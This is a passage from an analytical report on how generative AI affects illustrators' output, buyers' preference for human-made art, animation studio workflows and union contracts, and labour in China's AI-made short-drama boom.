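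Of these artists, 1,467 also had Instagram accounts that Lin could follow. The digital artists among them posted 24 percent less on DeviantArt but only 6 percent less on Instagram, a drop within the margin of error. Lin concludes that they kept drawing but withheld their work from DeviantArt. That is probably right, but the data are consistent with anything from an 18 percent fall to an 8 percent rise in Instagram posts, so they don't rule out a moderate drop in output.

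Favourites per work fell by about 6 percent relative to crafts, which is not a clear loss of attention, and the margin of error excludes a fall as large as Pixiv's. Lin attributes the missing posts to anger, or to fear of future competition. Two studies that Lin summarises support this. After the Chinese art site LOFTER added an image generator, artists posted 40 to 50 percent less, and they didn't return to their old level when the site removed it. Photographers on a stock site cut uploads by 40 percent after the site released their pictures in a dataset for AI research, although no AI images had entered their market.

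The 21 percent should therefore not count as lost work. Part of the fall on Pixiv may not be lost work either, since Kim and colleagues could not see what artists posted elsewhere. Withholding work can still cost an artist income, because companies recruit on DeviantArt. Lin probably missed the angriest artists, who had deleted their accounts before data collection began.

### The model of the emptied middle

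The best artists should keep their customers if some buyers still want better pictures than AI can make. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model a market where AI makes pictures very cheaply but only up to a quality ceiling, which artists can exceed at a greater cost. They predict that the middle of the quality range disappears.

A simplified example shows why being slightly better than AI isn't enough to make a living. Suppose AI pictures score 65 out of 100 for quality and sell for $5, and buyers will pay $2 for each extra point. An artist whose pictures score 70 can charge at most $5 + 5 × $2 = $15, and loses money if each picture takes $40 worth of time. The artist breaks even only at a score of 82.5, where the price reaches $40. Nobody makes a living from pictures that score between 65 and 82.5, even though they are better than the AI's. If AI pictures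 improve to 80, still at $5, the break-even score rises to 97.5, and almost every artist falls in the gap.

Zhang and Zhang also include the time buyers waste searching. A buyer's benefit from a picture is

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is its quality, p its price and θ how much this buyer cares about quality. D is the volume of AI pictures, β measures how much searching through them bothers the buyer, and η is a scaling constant. The last term also applies to people who want human work, so a flood of AI pictures can drive away an artist's customers even if they would never buy one.

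In Zhang and Zhang's simulation of 50 artists, the number still active falls almost to zero, then recovers to about nine, or 18 percent. This isn't a forecast, because they chose the settings so that some artists would survive and others would not. They also assumed that AI improves about five times faster at technical skill than at creativity, so unsurprisingly the survivors are the creative artists.

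The market data neither confirm nor rule out an empty middle. Goldberg and Lam's evidence that weaker artists left fits the model. But Lin found similar falls on DeviantArt among artists whose earlier work had been more popular and those whose work had been less popular, and the best-paid freelancers on Upwork also lost work. None of these studies measured whether pictures slightly better than AI's became rare.

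### Do buyers pay more for human work?

Artists could avoid competing with AI on quality if buyers valued human work for its own sake. People like a picture less when they know that AI made it. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when researchers presented them as AI-generated. Artists who use AI for only part of a picture may also see their work rated lower. Experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the effect persisted even when the AI had only assisted a person.

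People apply the penalty to pictures they believe are AI-made, and they are often wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60 percent right, where guessing would give 50. Participants thought a human had made their own favourite picture 76.6 percent of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite. Without reliable labels, people who mean to favour human artists can still end up admiring AI pictures.

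People don't always pay more for a picture they like more. In *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work than for AI work. But the survey had only 70 respondents, mostly students in Bangladesh, and the question was hypothetical. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson tested 654 people with real incentives. Participants rated a short story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

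That experiment involved text, but the stock marketplace gives similar evidence for pictures. Buyers there could see the AI labels and paid the same price either way, and about 60 percent of their purchases were AI images on the 2026 figures. Businesses that need a picture for a pamphlet apparently care little about who made it. The premium is more plausible for commissions. Shen and colleagues found that buyers of character portraits in the Chinese community they studied valued the artist's effort and the conversation during the work, and kept ordering from people even though they knew about AI tools.

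A market for human-made images depends on labels that buyers trust. Zhang and Zhang suggest verifying human artists so that buyers don't have to search through AI images, but platforms may have little interest in strict checks. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a model in which a platform's best policy shifts from strictly enforcing AI labels to not enforcing them at all as AI improves. Labels also don't automatically bring artists more viewers. From late October 2022, Pixiv labelled AI works, ranked them separately and let users hide them, yet illustrators still lost about 30 percent of their bookmarks. The filter was off by default, which may be why it helped so little.

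### Proving authorship in a livestreamed bet

Where platforms don't settle whether an artist used AI, some buyers and artists try to settle it themselves. In the Chinese commission community, a person who suspects an artist of using AI can challenge them to an *AI duidu*, a bet that the artist can draw a comparable picture live. One of Shen and colleagues' interviewees said that AI had "snapped" the chain of trust between artists and buyers, because no official tool can settle a suspicion.

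First the accuser makes the suspicion public, pointing to signs such as extra fingers or a necklace chain that breaks off. The two sides then agree on rules, and each deposits a stake with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of a commission. Next, the artist draws on a livestream, usually for about two hours. The accuser often reveals the subject only after the stream has started, so the artist can't prepare an AI picture. Finally, certified artists and experienced buyers compare the new drawing with the disputed one and vote on whether the artist used AI.

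Accusers win most of these votes. In one case 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist, and in another 252 of 287 did. One participant guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves. The vote is weak evidence of AI use, though accusers may be choosing their targets well. It tests whether someone can draw, not whether they drew the disputed picture. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, as can a stand-in or someone copying from a reference off camera, while an honest artist may draw badly in front of a hostile audience. Shen and colleagues interviewed only three accused artists, and their sample included no case that an artist had won, so they probably heard too little about false accusations.

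When artists accused of using AI bet that they can prove their innocence by drawing in front of viewers, they bear most of the harm. One drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Another agreed to the bet believing that she only had to finish the drawing, and learned after losing that the rules were different. A third reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case. Refusing the bet is also risky, because people may take it as an admission of guilt. An artist who loses can be blacklisted and lose commissions, and the community has few ways to restore the reputation of someone who was innocent.

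Artists who are never accused of using AI also spend time preparing to prove that they didn't. They keep sketches, layered files and recordings of their work. The recordings may also help to sell the work, since respondents in Sultana and colleagues' survey picked process videos most often as a sign of effort, but buyers trust recordings less now that AI can fake them. Some artists may avoid trying a new style because a sudden change looks suspicious.

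### How many artists could the premium support?

To keep artists' total income the same, a premium on human work has to make up for the buyers who leave. If a share v of buyers stays and orders as much as before, prices must rise by a factor of 1/v. If the 72.9 percent in Sultana and colleagues' survey held for all buyers and the rest switched to AI, those who stayed would have to pay 37 percent more than before. If only half stayed, they would have to pay double. Artists may also need to spend time proving that their work is human-made. If this documentation adds 10 percent to the time each picture takes, the artist needs a 10 percent higher price to keep the same hourly pay.

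Surveys measure whether people would pay more for human work than for AI work, not whether they would pay what artists charged before AI. Someone who pays $10 for a portrait that AI could make for ten cents is paying 100 times the AI price, but if the same portrait cost $50 before AI, the price has still fallen by 80 percent. Artists' income can therefore fall sharply even when buyers pay a large premium over AI, and none of these studies shows buyers paying more than they used to.

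The premium is also likely to go mainly to artists whom buyers already trust. An artist with a large following and years of dated work can rebut a suspicion of using AI more easily than a beginner with three pictures online. Personal commissions could still provide small incomes for many artists, since many fans seem to want a particular person's work. But the evidence from the stock marketplace is more relevant to illustrators who need a full-time income from companies, and buyers there showed little sign of paying for human authorship.

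## Which tasks animation studios hand to AI

Generated pictures are harder for an animation studio to use than for the buyer of a stock image, because each frame has to match thousands of others and the director has to be able to change any of them. In 2026 established studios seem to use generative AI mostly at the start of a production, for pictures the audience never sees. Near the end they rely on older, narrower AI for technical chores. For the steps in between, where artists make the drawings that reach the screen, the public evidence of AI use is mostly short films, trials and announcements.

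Studios rarely list the tools they use to make a film. They have reasons to praise AI to investors and to play it down to artists and fans, so evidence from a named production is better than a general statement. Even finished films are a poor guide to current practice, because a feature takes several years to make and one released in 2026 mostly reflects decisions from 2023 or 2024.

### Concept art and storyboards

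Image generators suit concept art because a rejected picture costs almost nothing and doesn't have to match any other. Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, in *The Limits of Disruption*, interviewed visual-effects workers and analysed news coverage from the first half of 2025. They found that people valued AI mainly for early ideas, quick prototypes and help with decisions. (Visual-effects companies mostly add digital images to live-action films, but they share many steps and much software with computer animation.)

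Netflix's rules for the companies that make its shows also treat this stage as low-risk. According to Cineuropa, a production can use generative AI for mood boards, reference images and temporary mock-ups as long as it tells its Netflix contact beforehand. The rules don't show whether artists work this way. If they do, lost work would be hard to see, because a studio that explores ideas with a generator may still hire a concept artist, but for, say, ten weeks instead of fifteen.

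There is less evidence about storyboards. *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* (Alexa, 2024) reports that Shion Takeuchi, who created the Netflix series *Inside Job*, described executives experimenting "in the hopes of completely automating storyboarding". That is a second-hand account of what some executives hoped for in 2024, and no established studio seems to have named a production that it storyboarded with AI. A studio that generated the panels would still need someone to decide the acting and camera angles.

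In Japan, Toei Animation told investors in 2025 that it might use AI for simple storyboard layouts, colouring, in-betweening and turning photographs into backgrounds. It was describing plans, not its current productions.

### Backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to generate than characters because they usually stay still. Netflix's Japanese branch tested AI-generated backgrounds in January 2023 with *The Dog & The Boy*, a three-minute film by WIT Studio and the AI company rinna. An artist drew a layout, an image generator turned it into a painting, and a person touched up the result. The credits listed the background designer as "AI (+Human)". Netflix presented the film as a response to the shortage of anime workers, but many artists replied that the real problem was low pay.

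A larger test followed in March 2025, when Japanese television broadcast *Twins Hinahima*. Its makers said that they had used AI in more than 95 percent of the shots, for characters as well as backgrounds, and that artists had corrected the output. The figure counts every shot in which they used AI at all, so it doesn't measure how much of the work AI did. Both productions were partly demonstrations of the method, and neither is evidence that ordinary weekly series use it.

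### In-betweening and colour

According to a 2025 report by Audrey Schomer for the research company Luminate, summarised by Cartoon Brew, AI may automate steps such as in-betweening and colouring. The report also cites Animaj, the French company behind the preschool series *Pocoyo*, which claims that its own AI models cut production time by 85 percent while human animators refine the final look.

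Animaj has an interest in reporting a large time saving, and "production time" could mean hours of work or weeks until delivery. A studio can shorten its schedule by doing two steps at once without reducing the hours of work. *Pocoyo* is also unusually well suited to AI animation. Its characters are simple, they often stand against plain white, and earlier seasons supply plenty of finished animation to train a model on. A feature film with new characters has none of these advantages.

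The small trial of an in-betweening model described earlier gives a more useful number, a saving of 71 percent in two animators' working time.

Some studios have used narrow models of this kind for years. For *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse* (2018), Sony Pictures Imageworks trained software to predict where its artists would place the ink lines on a moving face. Animators then adjusted the lines. The software learned from the studio's own drawings and did one small task, so the artists kept control of the character.

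Colouring seems well suited to automation because the model sheet already specifies every colour, and ordinary software has filled closed outlines for decades. Part of the saving therefore came long before AI image generators. American studios also have few of these tasks left to automate at home, because they sent most television in-betweening and painting abroad in the 1980s and computer animation needs no in-betweeners. If AI takes over more of this work, subcontractors in countries such as South Korea will probably lose more hours than artists in Los Angeles.

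### Rendering and compositing

AI is most firmly established in the technical steps at the end of production. Software renders a frame of computer animation by following rays of light through a digital scene. With too few rays the picture looks speckled, but following more can take hours. A denoiser is a model that predicts the clean picture from a speckled one. Narayan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the major studios' denoisers cut rendering time considerably without lowering image quality. Visual-effects companies also use AI to remove unwanted objects and to help with rotoscoping, the tracing of a figure frame by frame to separate it from its background.

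Pixar used a neural network in *Elemental* (2023) to give the flames of the film's fire characters a more drawn look. Artists still designed the characters and the style that the network copied.

In LAist's *AI is again at the center of Hollywood labor negotiations*, Brandon Jarratt, a technical director at Disney who worked on the animation union's AI report, said that members generally favour tools that make things faster for computers, but not ones that speed up their own creative work. This distinction works well for denoising but less well for rotoscoping, which people used to do by hand.

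Anthropic connected its language model Claude to Blender and to Autodesk and Adobe products in spring 2026, according to headlines in Cartoon Brew's *Artificial Intelligence Archives*. Such an assistant could write small programs or organise files without generating any images, so its use would be hard to notice in the finished film.

### Separate AI projects at Netflix and Amazon

Streaming companies have the most ambitious plans. In 2025, Netflix used generated footage of a collapsing building in the live-action series *El Eternauta*. In spring 2026, it began hiring for INKubator, which its job postings called a "GenAI-native animation studio". Cartoon Brew reported that the postings described animated shorts, AI throughout the pipeline and output of feature-film quality. The postings show that Netflix is spending money on the idea, but they don't show whether the method works.

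Amazon announced its first generative-AI animation projects in May 2026, including *Punky Duck*, a series from the director Jorge Gutierrez. Gutierrez defended the partnership, then apologised to critics and dropped out the same week. Another project used the character Good Advice Cupcake, whose creator, Loryn Brantz, condemned BuzzFeed's plans for it as "an assault on artists everywhere". A month later, anti-AI protesters disrupted the premiere of Hisko Hulsing's *Danse Macabre* at the Annecy animation festival in France. The festival's artistic director condemned the protest.

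Gutierrez's withdrawal shows that an angry response can make a studio lose a well-known director, at least where the director's name helps to sell the series. Such a response would matter much less for shows whose directors few viewers know, such as the phone serials that companies in China already make mostly with AI.

### How much time would a studio save?

Suppose in-betweening and colour account for 4,000 of the 10,000 hours of human work in a production. If AI cuts those 4,000 hours by 80 percent, to 800, the whole production takes 6,800 hours, 32 percent less than before.

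This assumes that nobody has to check what the AI did. Let f be the share of hours that the two steps take, s the cut in those hours, and c the extra time for checking and correction as a share of the steps' original hours. Total hours then fall by

f × (s − c)

With f = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the results are:

| Checking and correction (c) | Extra hours | Total hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,800 | −32% |
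| 10% | 400 | 7,200 | −28% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 7,800 | −22% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 8,800 | −12% |
| 80% | 3,200 | 10,000 | none |

Checking takes time even when the AI makes few mistakes. If it gets 95 percent of the shots right in a 300-shot episode, someone has to repair only 15 but has to look at all 300 to find them.

The 71 percent saving in the in-betweening trial already accounts for correction time. If AI saved as much on colouring, total hours in this example would fall by about 28 percent (0.4 × 0.71). If Animaj's 85 percent referred to hours of work, AI would have to do most of the other steps too, because removing in-betweening and colouring completely would save only 40 percent.

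Automation can cut costs by a much smaller percentage than it cuts hours. Suppose in-betweeners and colourists earn $20 an hour, and everyone else, including the people who check the AI's work, earns $40. The original production costs $320,000 in wages. With 1,000 hours of checking, wages fall 7.5 percent to $296,000, while total hours fall 22 percent. The studio also has to pay for software and computing. A studio that already buys these steps cheaply from abroad therefore has less reason to automate them than one would expect from the number of drawings.

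### Directors need exact changes

If a director likes a shot but wants one sleeve to be longer, an artist in a conventional production changes the sleeve and leaves everything else alone. An image generator making the same change may also move a finger or alter the light, so the studio has to check the whole picture again, along with the shots on either side.

Narayan and colleagues use the term "determinism" for the underlying requirement that the same inputs produce the same output every time. Several departments work on a shot over months, and each relies on the others' work staying the same. If a lighting artist reopens a shot in March, the character should look exactly as it did in January. Studios can fix a generator's random starting noise to get the same picture twice, but that doesn't help much when the director wants a small change to the prompt or when the vendor replaces the model.

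File formats are another obstacle. Visual-effects studios usually work with OpenEXR files, which record a very wide range of brightness and can store extra layers, such as each object's distance from the camera. A compositor uses these layers to darken a background or put fog behind a character. Many AI tools work with 8-bit images, which have only 256 levels each of red, green and blue, and no separate layers. These images may look fine on a phone, but a compositor can't adjust them much.

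The people who found AI useful for ideas also told Narayan and colleagues that these limits kept them from using it in final images. The study covers early 2025, and newer tools edit pictures more precisely. This has reduced the problem but not solved it, because characters still change between shots, as the outside tests of video models showed.

### Clients' rules and doubts about copyright

Many studios make shows for someone else, and the client can decide which tools they use. Netflix's guidance is the clearest public example. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five conditions under which a production can go ahead without further advice:

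- The output does not copy recognisable features of material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool does not store production data or train on it.
- The production uses a secure environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and stays out of the finished work.
- AI does not replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

A company that answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these has to ask Netflix. Generative AI in the final product needs written approval in advance, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, and TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reports that the rules also cover outside suppliers. A subcontractor that coloured an episode with a generative tool would therefore need approval, while an artist who used one to make a mood board would only need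 to tell Netflix.

These rules slow the adoption of AI but don't ban it. Netflix has reported around 300 productions that use AI, and because it wrote the rules, it can approve any use of AI it wants.

Copyright also gives studios a reason to keep people on character design, even when a generator could produce an attractive character in seconds. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt isn't enough to make someone the author of the resulting picture, though a person can still own what they add by editing or arranging AI material. An unprotected character would be a serious problem for a studio that earns money from toys and sequels, because a competitor might be free to copy it. An AI-made in-between is less risky, since the character in it comes from a human artist's design.

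Under its union contract, The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2026), Sony Pictures Animation keeps the right to reject AI output that could harm a film's copyright. It also promises to defend employees against legal claims over AI they used at work, if they followed company policy. Studios worry about infringing other people's rights as well as losing their own, and Disney and Universal have sued Midjourney for copyright infringement.

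### The cost of changing a working pipeline

Introducing a new method also takes time. Suppose connecting an AI tool to the existing software and training the staff takes 5,000 hours, and the tool then saves 2,200 hours per production, as in the example with 25 percent checking. The studio saves time overall only once it reaches its third production. If a better tool appears after the second and the studio has to start again, it never recovers the hours it spent introducing the first. Rapid progress in AI can therefore be a reason for studios to wait before adopting a tool.

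Executives speaking at the View Conference in Turin on 14 October 2026 generally described generative AI as part of a broader technological change, not as an immediate replacement for established methods (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). The seven speakers included Michelle Grady of Sony Pictures Imageworks, Janet Lewin of Industrial Light & Magic and Holly Edwards of Skydance Animation.

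Shawn Walsh of the visual-effects company Cinesite said that "dumping one entire process for something else that has an unknown end" is hard to do, and argued for gradual change that keeps filmmakers in control. Laurens Ehrmann, founder of the visual-effects studio The Yard, stressed that artists need to develop their judgement as tools speed up execution.

Walsh also expected visual-effects artists to remain necessary "for the foreseeable future" to manage the transition. This fits the idea that the tasks left to people gain value, but it doesn't show how many artists a studio would need. Executives who depend on those artists have a reason to sound reassuring in public.

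People selling AI gave a very different forecast at the same conference. Richard Kerris of Nvidia and Cristóbal Valenzuela, a co-founder of the video-AI company Runway, held a session called "Every Pixel Will Be Generated". In *View Conference’s AI Sales Pitches Were Exhausting* (2026), Lang, who edits Cartoon Brew, objected that the session's title presents a commercial ambition as a certainty. Lang also disputed the claim that everyone in animation already uses generative AI, because it didn't match private conversations at the event. Neither those conversations nor the sales pitches can substitute for a survey.

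### What the Animation Guild won in 2024

The Animation Guild negotiated a new contract in 2024 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the major studios. The guild's AI task force wanted to regulate AI rather than reject it. Cartoon Brew reports that members won written notice when a production uses generative AI and the right to discuss alternatives. They also got raises of 7, 4 and 3.5 percent over three years.

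The Animation Guild failed to win the terms that would have limited AI directly. According to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*, animators cannot refuse to use generative AI or stop studios from training models on their work. The contract sets no minimum number of artists per production. It requires at least three writers for a television series, but a studio can avoid this by hiring one writer or one team for the whole show.

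Matt Braly, the creator of the Disney series *Amphibia*, also pointed out that a studio could give a storyboard artist an AI-written script and expect the artist to fix its dialogue while drawing, without paying extra. Fixing the dialogue would be an unpaid version of the new tasks economists expect.

The guild defended the deal by arguing that producers would never have agreed to a ban and that a ban would have sent the work to non-union artists. Work went abroad after the failed 1982 strike, which supports the second point. Three members of the negotiating committee still said publicly that they would vote no, according to Animation Magazine (2024). In December 2024, 76.1 percent of voters approved the contract. The guild represents more than 6,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024).

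The executive board admitted that union contracts alone "cannot solve this challenge". It called for government regulation and for tax incentives that favour human-made work.

### The Sony contract and the next negotiations

Sony Pictures Animation has its own three-year contract with the union, which runs to September 2028. Its AI clause details how much freedom a studio keeps. The clause seems to come from the industry-wide deal, since it still refers to the producers' alliance.

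The Animation Guild's text allows Sony to require employees to use AI. Sony must give them advance written notice, and they can ask for a consultation if the production schedule leaves time for one. Sony cannot make employees hand over their prompts in a way that displaces a colleague. Twice a year, up to eight union representatives can ask which AI systems the company uses or plans to use, if they first sign a confidentiality agreement. If the union brings a complaint, the arbitrator cannot prohibit or restrict any AI system.

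An employee who permanently loses a job to new technology may get retraining or displacement pay. Displacement pay is one week's wages after one or two qualifying years and three weeks' wages after five to nine, rising to 19 weeks' wages after 29 years. A year normally counts only if the employee worked at least 200 days in it. Someone hired for a 30-week production works about 150 days, so many artists on short contracts would get nothing. The cost is too small to deter a studio from using a tool that saves thousands of hours.

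Another clause, which may matter more to the people who stay, keeps artists under the union contract while they write prompts or supervise an AI system. Sony therefore can't treat repairing AI frames as non-union work when its own artists do it. But either side can ask for a new pay rate if technology substantially changes a job, so the clause doesn't guarantee the old rates.

The union has kept growing since then. *Organizing success* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 97 percent of voting remote workers at DreamWorks approved their first contract on 21 August 2026. *DreamWorks Remote Workers Ratify First TAG Contract* (Lang, 2026) reports that they won the same wages and benefits as their colleagues. Production managers at Sony Pictures Animation also voted to join the union. *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (Lang, 2026) reports that visual-effects workers at Apple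 Studios got a first contract with some protections on AI. More members give the guild more leverage, but studios can still subcontract work abroad.

Voice actors have bargained separately through the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. In October 2026 they ratified four-year television animation contracts, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. The contracts expanded the actors' AI protections but don't cover the people who draw.

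The Animation Guild's main contract with the studios expires on 31 July 2027 (The Animation Guild, *Contracts & Wages*). The guild's parent union, IATSE, announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation on 4 December 2026 to study how AI affects entertainment workers (IATSE, 2026). Independent figures on hours and crew sizes would be useful in the 2027 talks, because the studios now hold most of that information.

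## AI-made short dramas in China: what happens when production costs fall by 80 to 90 percent

Companies that make short dramas for phone viewers in China switched most of their production to AI within about a year. They had fewer constraints than studios that work for Netflix or under a union contract, which have to fit AI into existing pipelines and agreements. A short drama, or micro-drama, tells its story in dozens of episodes that usually last a minute or two. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *从“拼量”到“提质”* (2026) describes one animated kind, the comic drama, as comic-style pictures that software animates, with voices, sound effects and music. The stories mostly come from comics and web novels.

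Nearly 90 percent of AI-made titles imitated live action in the second quarter of 2026, according to industry-association figures in China News Service's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026). The boom therefore threatens actors and film crews more directly than animators.

### How a small team makes an episode

In Xinhua's *One keystroke, a new career* (2026), Li Nan, who started a two-person team for AI-made animated dramas in April, describes how the team makes an episode. The team first refines the story outline and works out a detailed storyboard. An image generator then makes the frames in one visual style, with one set of character designs, and a video model turns them into moving shots. Finally, the team adds AI voices and assembles the episode with automatic editing software.

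Larger studios build these steps into their own systems. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes one such system at Qidian Interactive in Wuxi, where typing "script" produces an outline based on online trends and recent hits. A team leader checks the outline before the system drafts dialogue and storyboards. Staff can set the positions of characters and objects for the video model in three-dimensional space, which is roughly what a layout artist does.

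Staff then write a prompt for each shot. In one scene a man lunges for a pocket watch in a repair shop, and the prompt specifies the lens, the framing and a length of three seconds. The studio keeps its characters, locations, props and lighting in a library for later productions. On demanding projects, teams can spend hours or days changing prompts until a movement or composition works.

Many of the people behind Qidian's system are former animators, key-frame artists, lighting artists and cinematographers. They turn their skills into prompts, presets and workflows that colleagues can reuse. Chen Hao, who built the first version in about a month, had spent nearly a decade in visual effects. "I don't like AI, but I was forced to use it," he told Sixth Tone, explaining that one click sometimes produced something better than two or three days of his work.

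This is a new task for experienced artists, but it may not last. Once a preset works, the studio can use it without the person who made it. One Qidian executive also wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone. Nobody seems to have counted how many animators have found jobs like these.

### Does more output make up for smaller crews?

Xinhua's *제작비 90% 줄었지만 적자 면한 작품 1.3%...中 AI 영상, '콘텐츠 본질'로 돌파구* (2026), citing the brokerage Zhongtai Securities, reports that animated dramas and AI dramas in a live-action style cost 80 to 90 percent less to make in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. They cost only 2 to 10 percent as much as conventional short dramas. The article also reports that a conventional short drama took 40 to 50 people about 30 days, while an AI one takes 3 to 5 people about 10 days. Xinhua, a state news agency, gives no source for the crew sizes.

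Some of the more extreme claims about AI dramas were wrong. Early in 2026, word spread that three people had made the drama *Huo Qubing* in 48 hours for 3,000 yuan (about $450). According to the China Economic Times' *新质策源导刊丨AI微短剧“效率陷阱”* (2026), the drama's director later said that the 3,000 yuan covered only computing and that the other figures were badly inaccurate.

On 4 November, Cao Shumin, the head of China's broadcasting regulator, announced that almost 550,000 micro-dramas had come out in the first ten months of 2026. Caixin's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) reports that this was nearly 17 times the total for all of 2025, and that more than 94 percent of the dramas were AI-made.

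The crew sizes make it possible to estimate whether that growth is enough to keep the same amount of human work:

| | People | Days | Person-days per title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional short drama | 40–50 | 30 | 1,200–1,500 |
| AI short drama | 3–5 | 10 | 30–50 |

If 17 AI titles replace each conventional one, they need 510 to 850 person-days instead of 1,200 to 1,500, so total labour falls by 29 to 66 percent. Output would have to grow 24-fold to 50-fold to keep total labour from falling. At the pace of the first ten months, output for all of 2026 would reach only about 20 times the 2025 total.

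In *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) of Peking University estimate that short dramas took 36.85 million person-days of direct work in 2025, when the industry was making more than 3,000 titles a month. That comes to about 1,000 person-days per title, a slightly lower starting point than the previous estimate. From there, a 20-fold increase in titles would keep total labour from falling only if each AI title took at least 50 person-days. The researchers modelled these numbers from fieldwork and interviews because no official employment statistics exist. They also estimate that 690,000 people did this work, averaging about 53 days each, so a typical worker probably had other jobs too.

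### The other 6 percent

The calculation assumes that AI titles replaced conventional ones, but the official figures seem to contradict this. Six percent of 550,000 is 33,000, slightly more than the 2025 total of about 32,000 (550,000/17). If the remaining 6 percent were all conventional productions, film crews would have lost no work, and the 517,000 AI titles would have added 16 to 26 million person-days.

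Reports from film sets, by contrast, describe lower pay and fewer crews. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that by July leading actors' pay had fallen by more than half and mid-level actors' pay by more than 80 percent on average (Chen, 2026, *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*). In Los Angeles, where Chinese-style short dramas are also filmed for foreign viewers, a producer recalled that there were 30 or 40 crews a month in 2024 and 2025, but only eight in a good month by 2026.

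That recollection appears in *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* by the pseudonymous 旭日东升6831 (2026), which also gives figures for Hengdian, China's largest film-production base. Hengdian hosted 4,016 short-drama crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026, which the article calls a fall of at least 50 percent. But the monthly averages are 335 and 300, a difference of only about 10 percent. The article could still be right if most of the 2025 crews came early in the year, or if its figure covers only the months after the Spring Festival in February. All these reports concern live action, so they give no direct evidence about animators.

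The industry association's quarterly counts make the figures even harder to reconcile. According to Caixin, the association counted 239,000 new titles in the second quarter, of which 153,000 were AI dramas. That leaves 86,000 other titles in three months, while the regulator's figures allow for at most 33,000 in ten months.

Live action may have recovered somewhat in the spring. China News Service reports that releases doubled from April to May, and *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator has told platforms to fund live-action sections. But filming 86,000 dramas at 1,200 person-days each would take 103 million person-days, nearly three times the Peking University estimate for all of 2025, so most of these titles can't be new productions on the old scale. The count may include re-uploaded old dramas or the same drama on several apps, but the published figures don't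 show whether it does.

The official total for 2025 also seems to leave out most comic dramas. DataEye, a market-research firm, counted more than 60,000 of them that year on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The Securities Times' *AI漫剧市场大爆发 上市公司争相掘金* (2026) gives a different count of 37,583. Both numbers are larger than the official total for all micro-dramas on all platforms. People's Daily Overseas Edition notes that the regulator brought AI comic dramas into its formal review only at the end of 2025. This probably explains the gap. Adding comic dramas raises the 2025 total to between 70,000 and 92,000 and lowers the growth in 2026 from 17-fold to between six- and eightfold.

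### What happened to total labour?

If the official 2025 total covers mainly live action, the effect on total labour depends on how much live-action production survived. The 517,000 AI titles are about 16 times that total, and each takes 2 to 4 percent of the labour of a conventional drama, so together they need between a third and two-thirds of the labour the industry used in 2025. Total labour therefore fell if conventional production dropped by more than two-thirds, and rose if it dropped by less than a third. If the drop was between those two figures, the direction of the change depends on the actual crew sizes.

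The collapse in actors' pay suggests a large drop in production, while Hengdian's monthly averages suggest a small one. Total labour has probably fallen, but this is not proven. The evidence is stronger that labour per title has fallen, by about 96 to 98 percent on Xinhua's figures, because several studios describe teams of two to six people.

These numbers apply differently to animators. Xinhua puts the cost of ordinary television animation at about 500,000 yuan a minute and that of one AI-made series at about 20,000. At the ordinary rate, 100 minutes of comic drama would cost 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million), and nobody would have paid for tens of thousands of those. So most comic dramas probably didn't replace productions that would have hired animators. They may even have created some work for animators, though it may not be much, since the teams are small and include many newcomers.

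The 50-episode comic drama *明日周一* is a more realistic comparison. Ten people made it in 45 days, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition. That is 450 person-days, still about ten times as many as the AI dramas Xinhua describes. This is only one title, and the newspaper doesn't specify how much of it was made with AI.

### Few titles earn back their costs

Cheaper production has not made most producers profitable. DataEye counted 221,900 new AI dramas and comic dramas on Douyin in the first half of 2026. Only 2,886, or 1.3 percent, passed 50 million views, which DataEye treats as the break-even point. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) concludes that the other 98.7 percent lost money. But DataEye measured views, not profits, and the number of views needed to break even depends on a drama's budget.

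Platform payouts show why. According to Yicai Global's *Making Money From AI Comic Dramas Gets Harder as Platform Payouts Shrink* (2026), producers received 30 to 100 yuan per 10,000 views in the second half of 2025 but now get 5 to 10. At the new rates:

| Cost of the drama | Views needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| 1,715 yuan (20 minutes, one creator) | 1.7–3.4 million |
| 25,000–50,000 yuan | 50 million |
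| 100,000 yuan (100 minutes, high quality) | 100–200 million |

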